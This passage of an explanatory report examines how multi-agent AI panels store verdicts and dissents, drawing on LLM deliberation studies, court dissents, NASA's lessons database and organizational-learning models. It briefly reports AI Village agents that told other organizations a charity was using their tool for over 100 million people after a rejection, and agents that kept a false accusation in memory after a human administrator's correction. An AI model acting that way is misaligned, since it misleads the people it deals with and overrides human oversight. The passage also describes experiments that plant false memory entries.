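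Each line of the note also named the members who had stated the fact. The deciding model gave more weight to facts with several names, even though they had several names only because the researchers had given those facts to everyone. When the useful facts came from single members, removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points, even in notes that contained all 12 facts. When the useful facts came from several members, removing the names lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points.

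These results suggest that the refund panel should record both readings of the clause, with the reasons for each. Any count in the record should come from the members' independent first answers, not the vote after discussion.

No selection rule helps if members never state what they know. In unscripted discussions among copies of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, members stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full. A model that read the entire transcript chose correctly 25.6% of the time, while one that read no notes did so 35.9% of the time. Asking members to give their evidence before their recommendation raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 31 points but made no detectable difference for Qwen.

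*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes the same problem, in which groups of models converge while losing important facts and differences of opinion. It proposes shared ledgers of evidence as a remedy but leaves their design to future work.

### Showing both sides of a conflict

When stored claims conflict, most memory systems choose one and show only that. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with showing all the conflicting claims. Their system, DebateGraph, breaks long conversations into short factual statements and stores each with its source and date. For each question, three copies of gpt-oss-120b read the statements the system retrieved and debated for two rounds, and then a judge gave the final answer.

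For 122 questions, the researchers planted a false entry that contradicted a true one and carried a date 30 days later. They scored the answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Top-ranked claim only | All conflicting claims |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.116 | 0.456 |
| False entries that succeeded | 22 of 122 | 7 of 122 |
| Tokens per question | 11,318 | 11,550 |

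The F1 gain of 0.340 is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from 0.267 to 0.414. But the design favors showing everything, because the system ranked recent claims higher and the false entry always had the later date. The top-ranked claim was therefore usually false, and the debaters often never saw the true one. A better ranking might have narrowed the gap.

An earlier run had found a much smaller effect, a gain of 0.084 on 51 questions. In that run, DebateGraph considered at most 40 stored statements per question and chose them by their closeness to the people and things the question named, regardless of what it asked. It retrieved the planted conflict for only 12 of the 51 questions, so most debates had the same prompt in both conditions. With a limit of 200 statements, it could retrieve 40 of the 51 conflicts. Khan and colleagues had set the limit of 40 in advance.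 They raised it after discovering the problem and report both sets of results. The refund shop could avoid this problem by storing each dissent in the same record as its verdict, so that a search finds both or neither.

The researchers also tried to block false entries before they reached the memory. Their filter gave higher scores to claims about people and things already in the memory. All of the false entries fit that description, compared with 53% of the true answers. The filter therefore rejected none of the 122 false entries at first, and only three after several repairs. In the run with the higher limit, it lowered F1 by 0.075, mainly because it marked true entries as out of date. A filter like this would be a poor way to judge dissents, because a correct objection may well raise something that the panel has not considered.

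Debaters given the full text of the conversation were more accurate than those using any form of retrieval, scoring 0.503, though on a different set of questions. The full text took about 147,000 tokens per question, 13 times as many as retrieval. An organization with short case files might reasonably use the full text.

All of these results come from one model. In a second set of 100 questions, based on Wikipedia, the system retrieved a conflict for 33. Showing the conflicts raised F1 by 0.111 on those 33 questions, but the effect across all 100 could be due to chance.

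DebateGraph also stores conflicting facts, such as two home towns for the same person, rather than dissents from verdicts, so extending its results to dissents is an inference. A verdict has an authority that a stored fact lacks, and a later panel might follow it and ignore the dissent printed beside it. None of these studies tested this by showing some panels a past verdict alone and others the same verdict with its dissent. In the DebateGraph experiment, the odd claim out was the false one, and debaters who saw it next to the true claim seldom adopted it, which is mildly reassuring given how many dissents are wrong.

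*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system in which each agent keeps a memory from its own point of view. In the demonstration, a company has given a client a 15% discount. One agent stores this as a sign of trust, another as a risky precedent and a third as lost profit. When a question arrives, each agent proposes an answer and may object to the others' answers, and a fixed rule determines which answers stand. If every agent objects to every other, as happened with one of four trial questions, the system reports the disagreement instead of choosing. Sadowski and Chudziak don't claim that the system improves decisions, and suggest a single account may suit questions with a definite right answer, such as the refund clause.

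### What written dissents change in court

Appellate judges have been writing dissents for far longer than AI panels have existed, so their work offers some evidence about what happens to dissents afterwards. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, start from the costs. The dissenter has to write the opinion, the majority's author has to answer it, and colleagues may resent it. In 1,025 published decisions of the US federal courts of appeals, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when a judge dissented and 3,354 when nobody did. The gap was just as large after they allowed for differences such as caseload and whether the court reversed the decision below. (Their introduction gives a lower figure, about 20%.)

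These burdens lead some judges to stay silent when they disagree. Epstein and colleagues calculate that three judges who each have a 70% chance of favoring a given side will disagree in 63% of cases. If they suppress nine out of ten disagreements, only 6.3% of cases will have a dissent. About 8% of the published decisions actually had one. Each member of the refund panel also has a 70% chance of misreading the clause. If members suppressed disagreements at the same rate, the files would contain about three dissents instead of 32, too few for a supervisor to notice a pattern.

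Published court opinions also leave out judges' first votes. One study that Epstein and colleagues cite compared Justice Byron White's votes in the Supreme Court's private conference with his votes in the published opinions. White moved from the minority to the majority in 22.5% of cases and from the majority to the dissent in 3.3%.

Later judges rarely cite dissents. In 206 Supreme Court cases with one dissenting opinion, later Supreme Court opinions cited the majority an average of 7.81 times and the dissent 0.24 times. They never cited 175 of the dissents. In the courts of appeals, the averages were 145 and 1.5. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) reports that about 60% of split votes in the European Court of Human Rights' seven-judge chambers have a single dissenter, and that dissents often lead to nothing further.

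Citations probably understate the influence of dissents. Lower courts have to follow the majority opinion and have little reason to cite the dissent. The majority's author may also have revised the ruling to meet the dissenter's objections before the court published it. *Minority Will* points out that a dissent can expose gaps in a ruling and encourage new lawsuits or legislation. A few Supreme Court dissents have become law, but these are exceptions that required a later court or legislature willing to reopen the question.

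Psychologists have found clearer effects when the dissenter is present. Serge Moscovici showed that a minority that consistently holds its view can shift a majority's judgment. Charlan Nemeth argued that dissent leads groups to consider more possibilities even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members held different pieces of information made better decisions if they disagreed at the start. However, only a dissenter who is present can repeat the point and answer replies. This is a guess, but an objection that appears in many files might have some of the influence of a consistent minority.

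A dissent can also prompt someone else to review the case. According to Epstein and colleagues, a dissent raises the chance that the Supreme Court will hear an appeal, although the chance remains very small. The refund shop could have its supervisor review every split decision and store the rulings for later panels. Its panel gives about 66 wrong verdicts in 1,000 requests. The supervisor would find 48 of them by checking the 288 split decisions, compared with about 19 in a random sample of the same size. This check would miss the other 18 wrong verdicts because they are unanimous, and 17 of those are on the clause.

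## Why lessons-learned databases go unused

Stored rulings help only if whoever decides the next case reads them. NASA has kept a searchable collection of lessons from its projects for more than 30 years, and auditors have twice asked its project managers whether they use it. Many did not, and those who did often said it hadn't helped.

### How a lesson enters NASA's database

NASA set up its Lessons Learned Information System on paper in 1992 and moved it to the web in 1994, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). A lesson can come from a success or a failure, but it must be factually correct, matter to operations, and identify a specific design, process or decision. For example, the Landsat 7 satellite team tested the solar array early in development and found problems that could have delayed the program. The lesson,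 described in the General Accounting Office's *NASA* (2002), is to test early any parts that unfold in space.

Under NASA's 2005 rules, an employee submits a lesson to a committee at one of the agency's centers. The committee checks the lesson, with a specialist if necessary, and adds a recommendation. A manager at the center then clears the text for export controls, patents, legal problems and public relations. Finally, a manager at headquarters reviews it and a curator uploads it.

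In 2002 NASA's database held more than 900 lessons, and GAO found that nobody went back to check whether they still applied. NASA told managers to consult the database before each major milestone, but they had to search for themselves, because the system did not send them anything. The office in charge counted visits and searches, but not how often a project applied a lesson.

### What managers did with it

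GAO began its inquiry after NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999. In the summer of 2001 it surveyed all 192 of NASA's program and project managers, and 115 of them gave usable answers. The figures below come from GAO's report on the inquiry and from its *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001).

| Managers' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not know of the system before the survey | 27% |
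| Had searched it at least once in the past two years | 45% |
| Had applied a lesson found through it | 17.5% |
| Had submitted at least one lesson in the past two years | 23% |
| Could seldom retrieve the right lesson at the right time | 58% |
| Found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time | 53% |

Nearly half of the managers had searched the database, but far fewer had found something they could apply, so neglect was only part of the problem. One manager complained of having to weed through irrelevant lessons to reach a few "jewels", and a project official said that reviewing the database took about two weeks. Contractors, who do much of NASA's work, had trouble getting access to it.

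Managers also had reasons not to contribute, since writing a useful lesson takes time and may mean admitting a mistake. One manager told GAO, "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up." In October 2002, NASA added an entry to the system titled *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database*.

Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General got similar answers from the managers of 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects that NASA launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the database and 12 had contributed to it, but only six called it useful. Some of the others said their projects were unique, or the lessons came from projects very different from their own. One manager had found nothing useful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box."

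In GAO's survey, NASA's managers said they learned lessons mainly from engineering reviews, project briefings and informal talks with colleagues. These work well within a program or center, but managers knew much less about lessons from other centers, which the database was supposed to provide.

### Money and rules

From 2006 to 2010, NASA spent about $2.9 million on its lessons-learned database and added 178 lessons, or roughly $16,000 per lesson, though some of that money paid for running the system and for other knowledge-sharing work. The database's budget reached $782,000 in fiscal year 2011.

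More money did not bring in more lessons. Between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California received $70,000 and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five. Part of Glenn's money supported agency-wide work, so the comparison is rough. Following the rules wasn't enough either, since the auditors found that Glenn was one of only two centers that fully complied with them. The other was the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which also ran its own lessons process for all of its projects. That process may explain the laboratory's record better than its budget does.

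Meanwhile, the requirement to use the database weakened. Rules from 2002 required managers to report at each major milestone how far they had applied earlier lessons. From 2007, the rules no longer explicitly required them to use the database, and managers had to archive their own lessons only when a project closed, by which time the people who had made the early design decisions might have left. Only 10 of the 28 managers knew that they had to contribute lessons.

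NASA had also planned to feed lessons into its training and engineering standards, so that engineers would meet them during ordinary work. Six of the ten centers didn't cross-reference lessons to their standards. The agency reviewed the whole process once in the seven years after it adopted the 2005 rules, and the auditors considered that review inadequate. So when a manager read a lesson, NASA had no reliable way to tell whether it had changed a plan.

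The auditors questioned whether the system was worth its cost. NASA's chief engineer defended it by citing monthly usage figures, but agreed to appoint a chief knowledge officer and to produce a strategy by March 2013. NASA had drafted a similar strategy in 2002 and never finalized it, which gave reason to doubt this promise.

The database is still running. NASA's *Lessons Learned*, an undated page on the agency's website, calls it the "principal mechanism" for collecting and sharing lessons, and NASA (2018) lists its contents as a public dataset in a catalog entry that the agency modified in April 2025. The website describes four steps: collect, record, disseminate and apply. NASA now also spreads lessons through courses, webinars and articles, and applies them by changing checklists, handbooks and policy. In principle, this addresses several of the auditors' criticisms, but the website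 gives no figures for how many lessons are applied.

### Columbia and the lessons of Challenger

A well-known lesson can still have no effect on a decision. Engineers learned from the failure of Mars Observer, launched by NASA in 1992, to keep a spacecraft sending data during critical maneuvers. GAO recounts that the designers of the Mars Polar Lander nevertheless did not have it send data during its descent. Without that data, investigators could name only a probable cause for the loss of the lander in December 1999.

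The two space shuttle accidents are a more serious case. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of its boosters. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. NASA had seen O-ring damage before the first accident and foam strikes before the second.

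The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) compares how NASA had handled the two faults. The shuttle's design allowed for neither. When each fault first appeared, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and this decision became a precedent. Because the shuttle kept coming home, later incidents seemed to confirm that it was behaving as expected. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster. Managers gave the problem a lower status than similar earlier ones and allowed the next shuttle to fly, and Columbia's last flight came directly after it.

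NASA's *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988) warned that people forget lessons as managers and management systems change. It also described a mistake in the discussion before the Challenger launch, when participants had to explain why NASA should not launch rather than why it should. NASA repeated this mistake in 2003. Engineers asked for images of Columbia in orbit to look for damage, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that might have proved it.

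The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's senior managers did not use the lessons database when making decisions. By then, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program had trained more than 5,000 people in the lessons of Challenger, while NASA had no similar program. But a better search tool probably would not have saved Columbia. Engineers across the agency knew about the foam strike the day after launch, and several were worried. They had to overcome an official judgment, repeated before many flights, that foam did not threaten safety.

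The engineers' 40-minute briefing on the possible damage also became a three-minute item in the managers' meeting. They noted only at the bottom of one slide that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the test data. One database of problems also understated how often foam strikes occurred, because it included them only if somebody had classified them as anomalies.

All of this is easier to see afterwards. As the board acknowledges, incidents alternated with uneventful flights, and each decision to fly seemed reasonable on its own. That is a good argument for keeping records of a whole series of cases, and a reason to settle in advance who has to prove what. In the refund shop, a member who wants to refuse a request under the 30-day clause could be required to show a count of more than 30 days from the delivery date. If the supervisor's ruling is only placed in the prompt,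 members can still decide that it doesn't apply.

### Reviews and checklists

After-action reviews, or debriefs, have better evidence behind them than lessons-learned databases. In a debrief, people who have just finished a task discuss what they intended, what happened, and what they should change. A 2013 meta-analysis by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples from earlier studies, with 2,136 participants in total, and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, or about 25%. At that size, the average participant in a debrief would do better than about 75% of people who had none. A 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found a slightly larger effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

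Debriefs avoid most of the problems that NASA's managers described. Participants were present when the mistake happened, don't have to search for anything, and often repeat the task soon afterwards. But the studies mostly measure whether a debrief helps its participants, so the figures are limited evidence about records. A database has to be useful to a stranger at another center five years later, which is harder, and neither meta-analysis compared debriefs with databases.

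In 2009, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief asked teams to hold this kind of workshop as soon as they finished a major piece of work. The chief engineer later conceded that the request had not measurably improved the centers' use of the lessons process. The workshops may still have helped the teams that held them, but a debrief serves a different purpose from a written record and doesn't guarantee that anyone will write one.

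A checklist builds the lesson into the task, so nobody has to look it up. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on a checklist that had surgical teams in eight hospitals around the world confirm basic points aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study compared each hospital before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed.

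A larger 2014 study by David Urbach and colleagues was less encouraging. It looked at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, after the province began requiring reports on checklist use. Deaths within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. These hospitals had less room to improve. Some teams may also have ticked the boxes without making the checks, much like the NASA manager who searched the database just to be able to say they had.

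For some lessons, changing the task can remove the chance of error. The refund shop could use a simple program to add the number of days since delivery to each request, so the models would not have to interpret the clause. This is probably the best fix for that error, and it needs no memory system. But it works only because someone has already noticed the pattern and found a precise rule, so the shop would still need records to discover the next problem of this kind. One project manager told GAO that the real work lay in "actually engineering the lessons into the processes", which was "costly and hard".

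### Agents that rediscover their own lessons

AI agents can also neglect their records. AI Village is a long-running project of AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do. Its agents run on models from several companies and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Each has a computer and a memory file, and all share a group chat. The project began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours.

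*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, describes agents that write a great deal for their successors. They produce onboarding guides but don't point new agents to them. They write lessons-learned documents and later rediscover the same lessons. They can now search the history of the Village, but they still don't routinely use it in their work. The agents don't fear for their careers and have time to read, so the excuses people give don't explain why these records go unused.

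The memory file is different because the program puts it into the agent's prompt at the start of every session. After every 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. Agents do act on these notes, sometimes too readily. A note that an issue "has been resolved" can stay in the file through several rounds of condensing after the doubts about it have been cut.

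In one project, the agents built a web tool to help people check whether they qualified for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International. The charity sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents saved this in memory as evidence that the tool was useful, for use in all later pitches. By the end, they were telling other organizations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

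Even a correction from a human didn't always get into the record. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, the group voted out an agent that had had a technical failure. A human administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real. The group let its vote stand, and one agent later wrote in its memory that the expelled agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

These observations come from an uncontrolled project and include no counts of how often agents ignored or misused a record. Kozobarich also describes TerraLingua, an experiment in which agents in a simulated world could leave written material behind. Information became more stable when later agents read and reworked that material, while unused material made little difference. In the Village, agents used the records that the program placed in front of them and mostly left alone those they had to look for.

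### What automatic retrieval changes

Systems such as MeMAD and R2-MAD already search for old cases automatically. This removes several of the reasons NASA's managers gave, because panel members don't need to know that the database exists, find time to search it or remember that they are supposed to. A program can also write a record after every case, so the database doesn't depend on busy people to contribute. Fear of blame may remain outside the panel, since a company could be reluctant to keep a searchable list of its own mistakes.

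Other causes of disuse remain in AI systems. A lesson such as "read the terms carefully" is as useless to a model as it is to a manager. A search can return a case about the wrong clause, and an old ruling can stay in the database after the shop has changed its terms. NASA's entries passed through a committee, a specialist and a headquarters review, but many managers still found them outdated or irrelevant. A program that saves every verdict automatically has none of these checks unless someone adds them.

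Automatic retrieval also makes bad records more dangerous. A manager who finds an irrelevant lesson can ignore it, and a lesson that nobody reads can't mislead anyone. So although NASA's database wasted money and left useful knowledge unused, its stale entries probably did little damage. A panel that receives a stale ruling in every prompt is less protected and may follow the ruling just because it is there, as the agents in the Village did with their notes about Heifer.

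An AI panel is easier to test than NASA, which could not plan the same mission twice to see what a lesson had changed. The refund shop can run the same requests with and without the supervisor's ruling. If the panel makes about as many errors on the clause either way, it is retrieving the ruling but not using it, a problem that counting searches would not detect.

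## What organizations learn from experience, and what they learn wrongly

A lesson can guide an organization's work even if nobody looks it up. A bank clerk who asks for a second signature on a large transfer may never have heard of the fraud that led the bank to require one. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call such practices routines, a term that covers rules, forms, procedures and technologies, along with the shared beliefs that support them. A routine preserves the lesson of an event but not its history, and it stays in use after the people who were there have left.

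In their account, organizations act mostly by matching a routine to a situation, not by working out the consequences each time. They change their routines gradually, depending on whether past results met a target. They can also keep a decision out of the routine by declaring that it is not a precedent. If the refund shop pays a late request as a goodwill gesture, it could record that the payment sets no precedent, so that the panel doesn't treat it as a ruling on the 30-day clause.

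Levitt and March saw a drawback in automatic retrieval, which in 1988 meant expert systems and office software. It makes old routines easier to find and retrieval more reliable, but when retrieval is unreliable, people sometimes try something new by accident or notice that a rule no longer makes sense. A program that puts the same ruling into every prompt removes most of those opportunities.

### Getting better at an inferior method

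Organizations learn which method to use while also getting better at the methods they already use, so good results reflect practice as well as the quality of the method. A competency trap occurs when an organization does well enough with an inferior method to keep using it, and never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine as examples, although economists have since disputed whether the keyboard is inferior.

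Suppose the refund panel counts days from the dates in customers' emails and, guided by 200 stored examples, gets 95% of deadlines right. A date-calculating tool could raise that to 99%. But in the first week with the tool, the panel has no examples of how to use it when an order arrives in two parcels, and gets only 92% right. A shop that compares the two results will keep the old method and store more examples of it, which will make the tool look even worse in the next trial.

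The trap is less likely when the new method is much better, because its advantage shows even with little practice. Getting better at a new method quickly also lowers the risk, but quickly settling on whichever method looks best at first raises it.

Stored successes could have this effect on AI agents. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of agents in industry, cites research in which agents tended to repeat what they had done on similar past tasks. Such an agent would keep using a familiar method even if its memory contained no evidence about the alternatives.

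### Lessons from outcomes the action did not cause

Superstitious learning occurs when people feel sure they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results. It is common when results hardly depend on what the organization does. In very good times, or with easy targets, almost any routine seems to succeed, and the organization becomes attached to whichever it tried first. In very bad times every routine seems to fail, so the organization keeps changing routines without finding one that works. Levitt and March add that managers who rise through a series of successes, some of them lucky, overestimate how far they can control risks.

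The refund panel could credit a useless rule for its success, because it already decides 97.2% of ordinary requests correctly. If it adopted a rule that made no difference, such as reading the customer's order history first, the chance that its next 20 ordinary verdicts were all correct would still be 0.972²⁰, or about 57%. A system that saved a rule after 20 successes in a row would save this one more often than not.

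The target can also be misleading. If the shop counts a refusal as correct unless the customer appeals, it records a success whenever a customer gives up. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they took each safe return of the shuttle as evidence that foam strikes were harmless. In both cases, the remedy is to check some of the apparent successes.

### Whether failures teach more than successes

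*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined the records of organizations that launch rockets into orbit for evidence of learning. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary in strategy+business, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, 426 of which failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They also kept 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, compared with 34% of what they had learned from successes.

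One explanation is that failure prompts an investigation. After the loss of Columbia, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA had investigated very little after the foam strike of October 2002, because that flight counted as a success.

However, the rocket study's statistical method may exaggerate learning from failure. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, list the study among several that estimate the chance of failure from running totals of past successes and past failures. When they applied this method to simulated data in which failures occurred at random and nobody learned anything, it still indicated that past failures made further failures less likely.

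We can see why by dividing a random series of attempts into stretches that each end with a failure. Within a stretch, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises until the failure. The calculation therefore links more successes to a higher chance of failure. Because the real chance never changes, this false effect must be offset by another, in which past failures appear to lower the chance of failure. Running totals also invalidate the usual test of statistical significance, which then reports effects far too often.

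Bennett and Snyder also applied the method to real liver transplants in the United States. The apparent learning from failure was only about half as large as when they assigned deaths at random. They then used a simpler test on 111,619 transplants to see whether a death within a day of one operation changed the risk for the next patient at the same center. The risk rose by about 0.7 percentage points from a base of about 1.1%. This estimate is imprecise, and a temporary problem at a center could have caused both deaths, but the result shows no sign of learning.

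Their argument makes the 89% and 34% figures much less secure, but it doesn't refute the rocket study, because, as they acknowledge, the study's other controls may have reduced the problem. The argument also fits fieldwork in hospitals and companies, which has mostly found that organizations fail to learn from everyday errors. Executives told the management scholar Amy Edmondson that perhaps 2% to 5% of their organizations' failures deserved blame, but that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. As a result, many failures went unreported.

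A developer could easily make the same mistake with an AI panel's logs. If they predicted each verdict's accuracy from running totals of right and wrong verdicts, they could find "learning" in a panel with no memory. Researchers use this kind of calculation well beyond studies of failure, according to *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), the Academy of Management's announcement of the paper's award.

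### How quickly organizations forget

The evidence that organizations improve with practice is stronger, especially in manufacturing. In the 1930s, engineers found that the labor needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard tested whether such gains last, using Lockheed's records of the labor hours spent on each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984.

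At first, the L-1011 followed the usual pattern. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours per plane began to rise, although Lockheed's total experience kept growing. Benkard found that a strike in 1977 did not explain this. Output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and he tested whether experience fades when production slows, with the formula:

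experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes finished last month

The best estimate of δ, the share of experience retained each month, was 0.96, so the firm keeps 61% of its experience after a year (0.96¹²). At that rate, a factory that finishes three planes a month can never accumulate experience worth more than 75 planes (3 ÷ 0.04). A year without production would raise the labor needed for the next plane by roughly 36% to 43%.

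Individual workers didn't necessarily forget this much. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and couldn't always rehire them. Its union contract let senior workers move into other jobs, so a single vacancy could shift as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Experience also carried over only partly to a new version of the plane with a shorter body. Benkard estimates that about 70% of the tasks were the same for that version.

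Organizations that make simple products also forget. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. Costs fell as the stores gained experience, but the knowledge behind the savings faded quickly. It spread between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners, even though all belonged to the same chain.

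A written record prevents part of this loss because it remains when people leave. A new model can read the rulings that an old one received. But the record also keeps mistakes that the organization would have lost when people left, and newcomers bring different views as well as less experience.

### March's model of members and a shared code

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, built a simple computer model of the trade-off between exploitation (using and refining what an organization already knows) and exploration (trying alternatives). Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organizations that learn from results tend to explore too little.

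In the model, reality consists of 30 independent facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. Fifty members each hold a belief about every fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organization also has a code, its official set of beliefs, which starts at 0 on every fact. Two things then happen in each period:

- Members learn from the code. Where the code takes a position and a member's belief differs, the member adopts the code's position with probability p₁.
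- The code learns from its best members. The program finds the members who are right about more facts than the code. If most of them disagree with the code on a fact, the code changes to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who don't.

With p₂ = 0.5 and k = 2, for example, the code has a 75% chance of changing. Nobody observes reality directly, so knowledge improves only because the code copies the beliefs, true and false, of members who happen to know more, and the other members copy the code. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, and learning stops whether or not the shared beliefs are true.

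Fast learning by members raises their own knowledge at first, because the code is usually better than the average member. But it also removes the disagreement from which the code could improve. Consider one member who knows more than the code and disagrees with it on a single fact, about which the member is right. The correct belief survives if the code adopts it before the member gives it up. The chance of this is p₂ ÷ [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)], which gives:

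| | Member conforms slowly (p₁ = 0.1) | Member conforms quickly (p₁ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes quickly (p₂ = 0.5) | 91% | 53% |
| Code changes slowly (p₂ = 0.1) | 53% | 11% |

March ran the full model 80 times for each setting. Final knowledge was by far the highest when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly. When members learned quickly, a slower code did better, which the single-fact example doesn't show. This is probably because a fast code picks up some false beliefs early, and fast members adopt them before anyone can correct them.

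A mixture of fast and slow learners reached higher final knowledge than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit during the process, so members have little reason to volunteer to be slow.

### Why some turnover can help

March then let members leave at random and replaced them with newcomers who had random beliefs. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, so turnover lowered the members' average knowledge. If members learned the code quickly, however, moderate turnover improved the code, because a few newcomers held correct beliefs where the code was wrong. If members learned slowly, the group already had enough disagreement, and turnover only reduced its experience.

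Turnover matters more when the world changes. In another set of runs, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose, then fell to the level of guessing, because everyone had come to agree and nobody noticed the changes. When each member had a 10% chance of being replaced per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. March adds that newcomers help much less if the organization chooses people who already agree with the code.

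### A panel of copies that reads one record

The refund panel resembles this model if the shared record is the code and the three AI models are the members. Then p₁ is the chance that an AI model follows the record against its own reading, and p₂ reflects how readily the shop corrects the record when a member knows better. The comparison is an inference from a model of human organizations, and the panel differs from them in several ways that affect it.

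Copies of one model can add less correct information to the record than the members in March's model could. His members began with random beliefs, so somebody was usually right, whereas the copies share a tendency to misread the clause. If they answer independently and each has a 30% chance of reading it correctly, at least one does so in 66% of cases. If the record contains the wrong rule, and a member who would have read the clause correctly follows the rule 90% of the time, each member's chance of giving the correct reading drops to 3%, and the chance that at least one does so to 9%. The panel would then produce a correct objection in about 4 of the 50 clause requests instead of 33.

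Replacing one copy of a model with another would not bring the benefit March found in turnover, because the new copy has the same leaning and reads the same record. A model from another company might bring it, if it makes different errors. Sharing records between two panels of the same model would not solve the problem either. Levitt and March warn that organizations overestimate the evidence they get from one another when their experiences aren't independent, and that some of it repeats what they already knew.

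AI panels also have two advantages over March's members. The shop can restore any disagreement the panel started with by leaving the record out of the prompt, because a model with fixed weights then returns to its original leaning. A person who has adopted the official view may not be able to forget it. The supervisor can also correct the record directly, even if all three members misread the clause.

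That second advantage depends on the supervisor seeing the mistake. Suppose the shop changes its terms so that the 30 days run from purchase, but the recorded rule still counts from delivery. The panel will pay some refunds it should refuse. Customers don't appeal a payment, so the supervisor may never hear about these errors, and the panel's apparent success will make the outdated rule look correct.

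### What experiments with AI agents add

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) tests parts of this argument. People and AI agents guessed positions on a grid and could copy one another. Language-model agents copied more than people or any other kind of agent, but their copying was the most weakly related to their scores. In a version where these agents began far apart, the average distance between their guesses fell to 2 or 3 cells by round 15, while for people it fell from 43 to 10. In March's terms, the language-model agents would be fast learners, though they seem to choose poorly whom to learn from.

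*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found a similar problem when agents had to choose which other agents to work with. They often settled on an early favorite for no good reason, and in one set of tests they did worse than agents choosing at random. Guidance that made them explore more improved their results considerably. This looks much like a competency trap, in which an early choice prevents the agent from learning about better ones.

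Removing memory does not necessarily restore variety. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), simulated groups without memory used a wider range of words but expressed a narrower range of meanings. So copies of one model can converge even without a shared record, because of their shared training. *MemCollab* (2026) offers some support for mixing models instead. Its memory, built by comparing different models' attempts at the same tasks, worked better than memory drawn from a single model's attempts.

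In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) applies March's trade-off to the design of agent memory. The paper describes a document-writing system with seven agents, some of which deliberately keep no history, while the system as a whole keeps records across tasks. Waites argues that agents with memory will drift towards whatever worked before. The system wrote most of the paper's text under Waites's direction. The argument is more a design proposal than a test of March's predictions.

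The refund shop could try a similar arrangement by hiding the record from one of its three members. With the wrong rule on file, and the same assumptions as before, the number of clause requests with a correct objection would rise from about 4 in 50 to about 17. When the record is right, however, the member without it will often misread the clause. If the others follow a correct rule as readily as a wrong one, the panel's errors would rise from about one in 50 to about five. Adding a fourth model that reads no record and has no vote would avoid that increase, but would require one more answer per request.

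## How a recorded verdict pulls the next decision

The refund example assumes that a panel member follows a wrong rule in the record 90% of the time. That figure is made up, but several experiments have measured how closely a model's decision follows an earlier verdict or score, and one of them used refund requests.

### Anchoring in people

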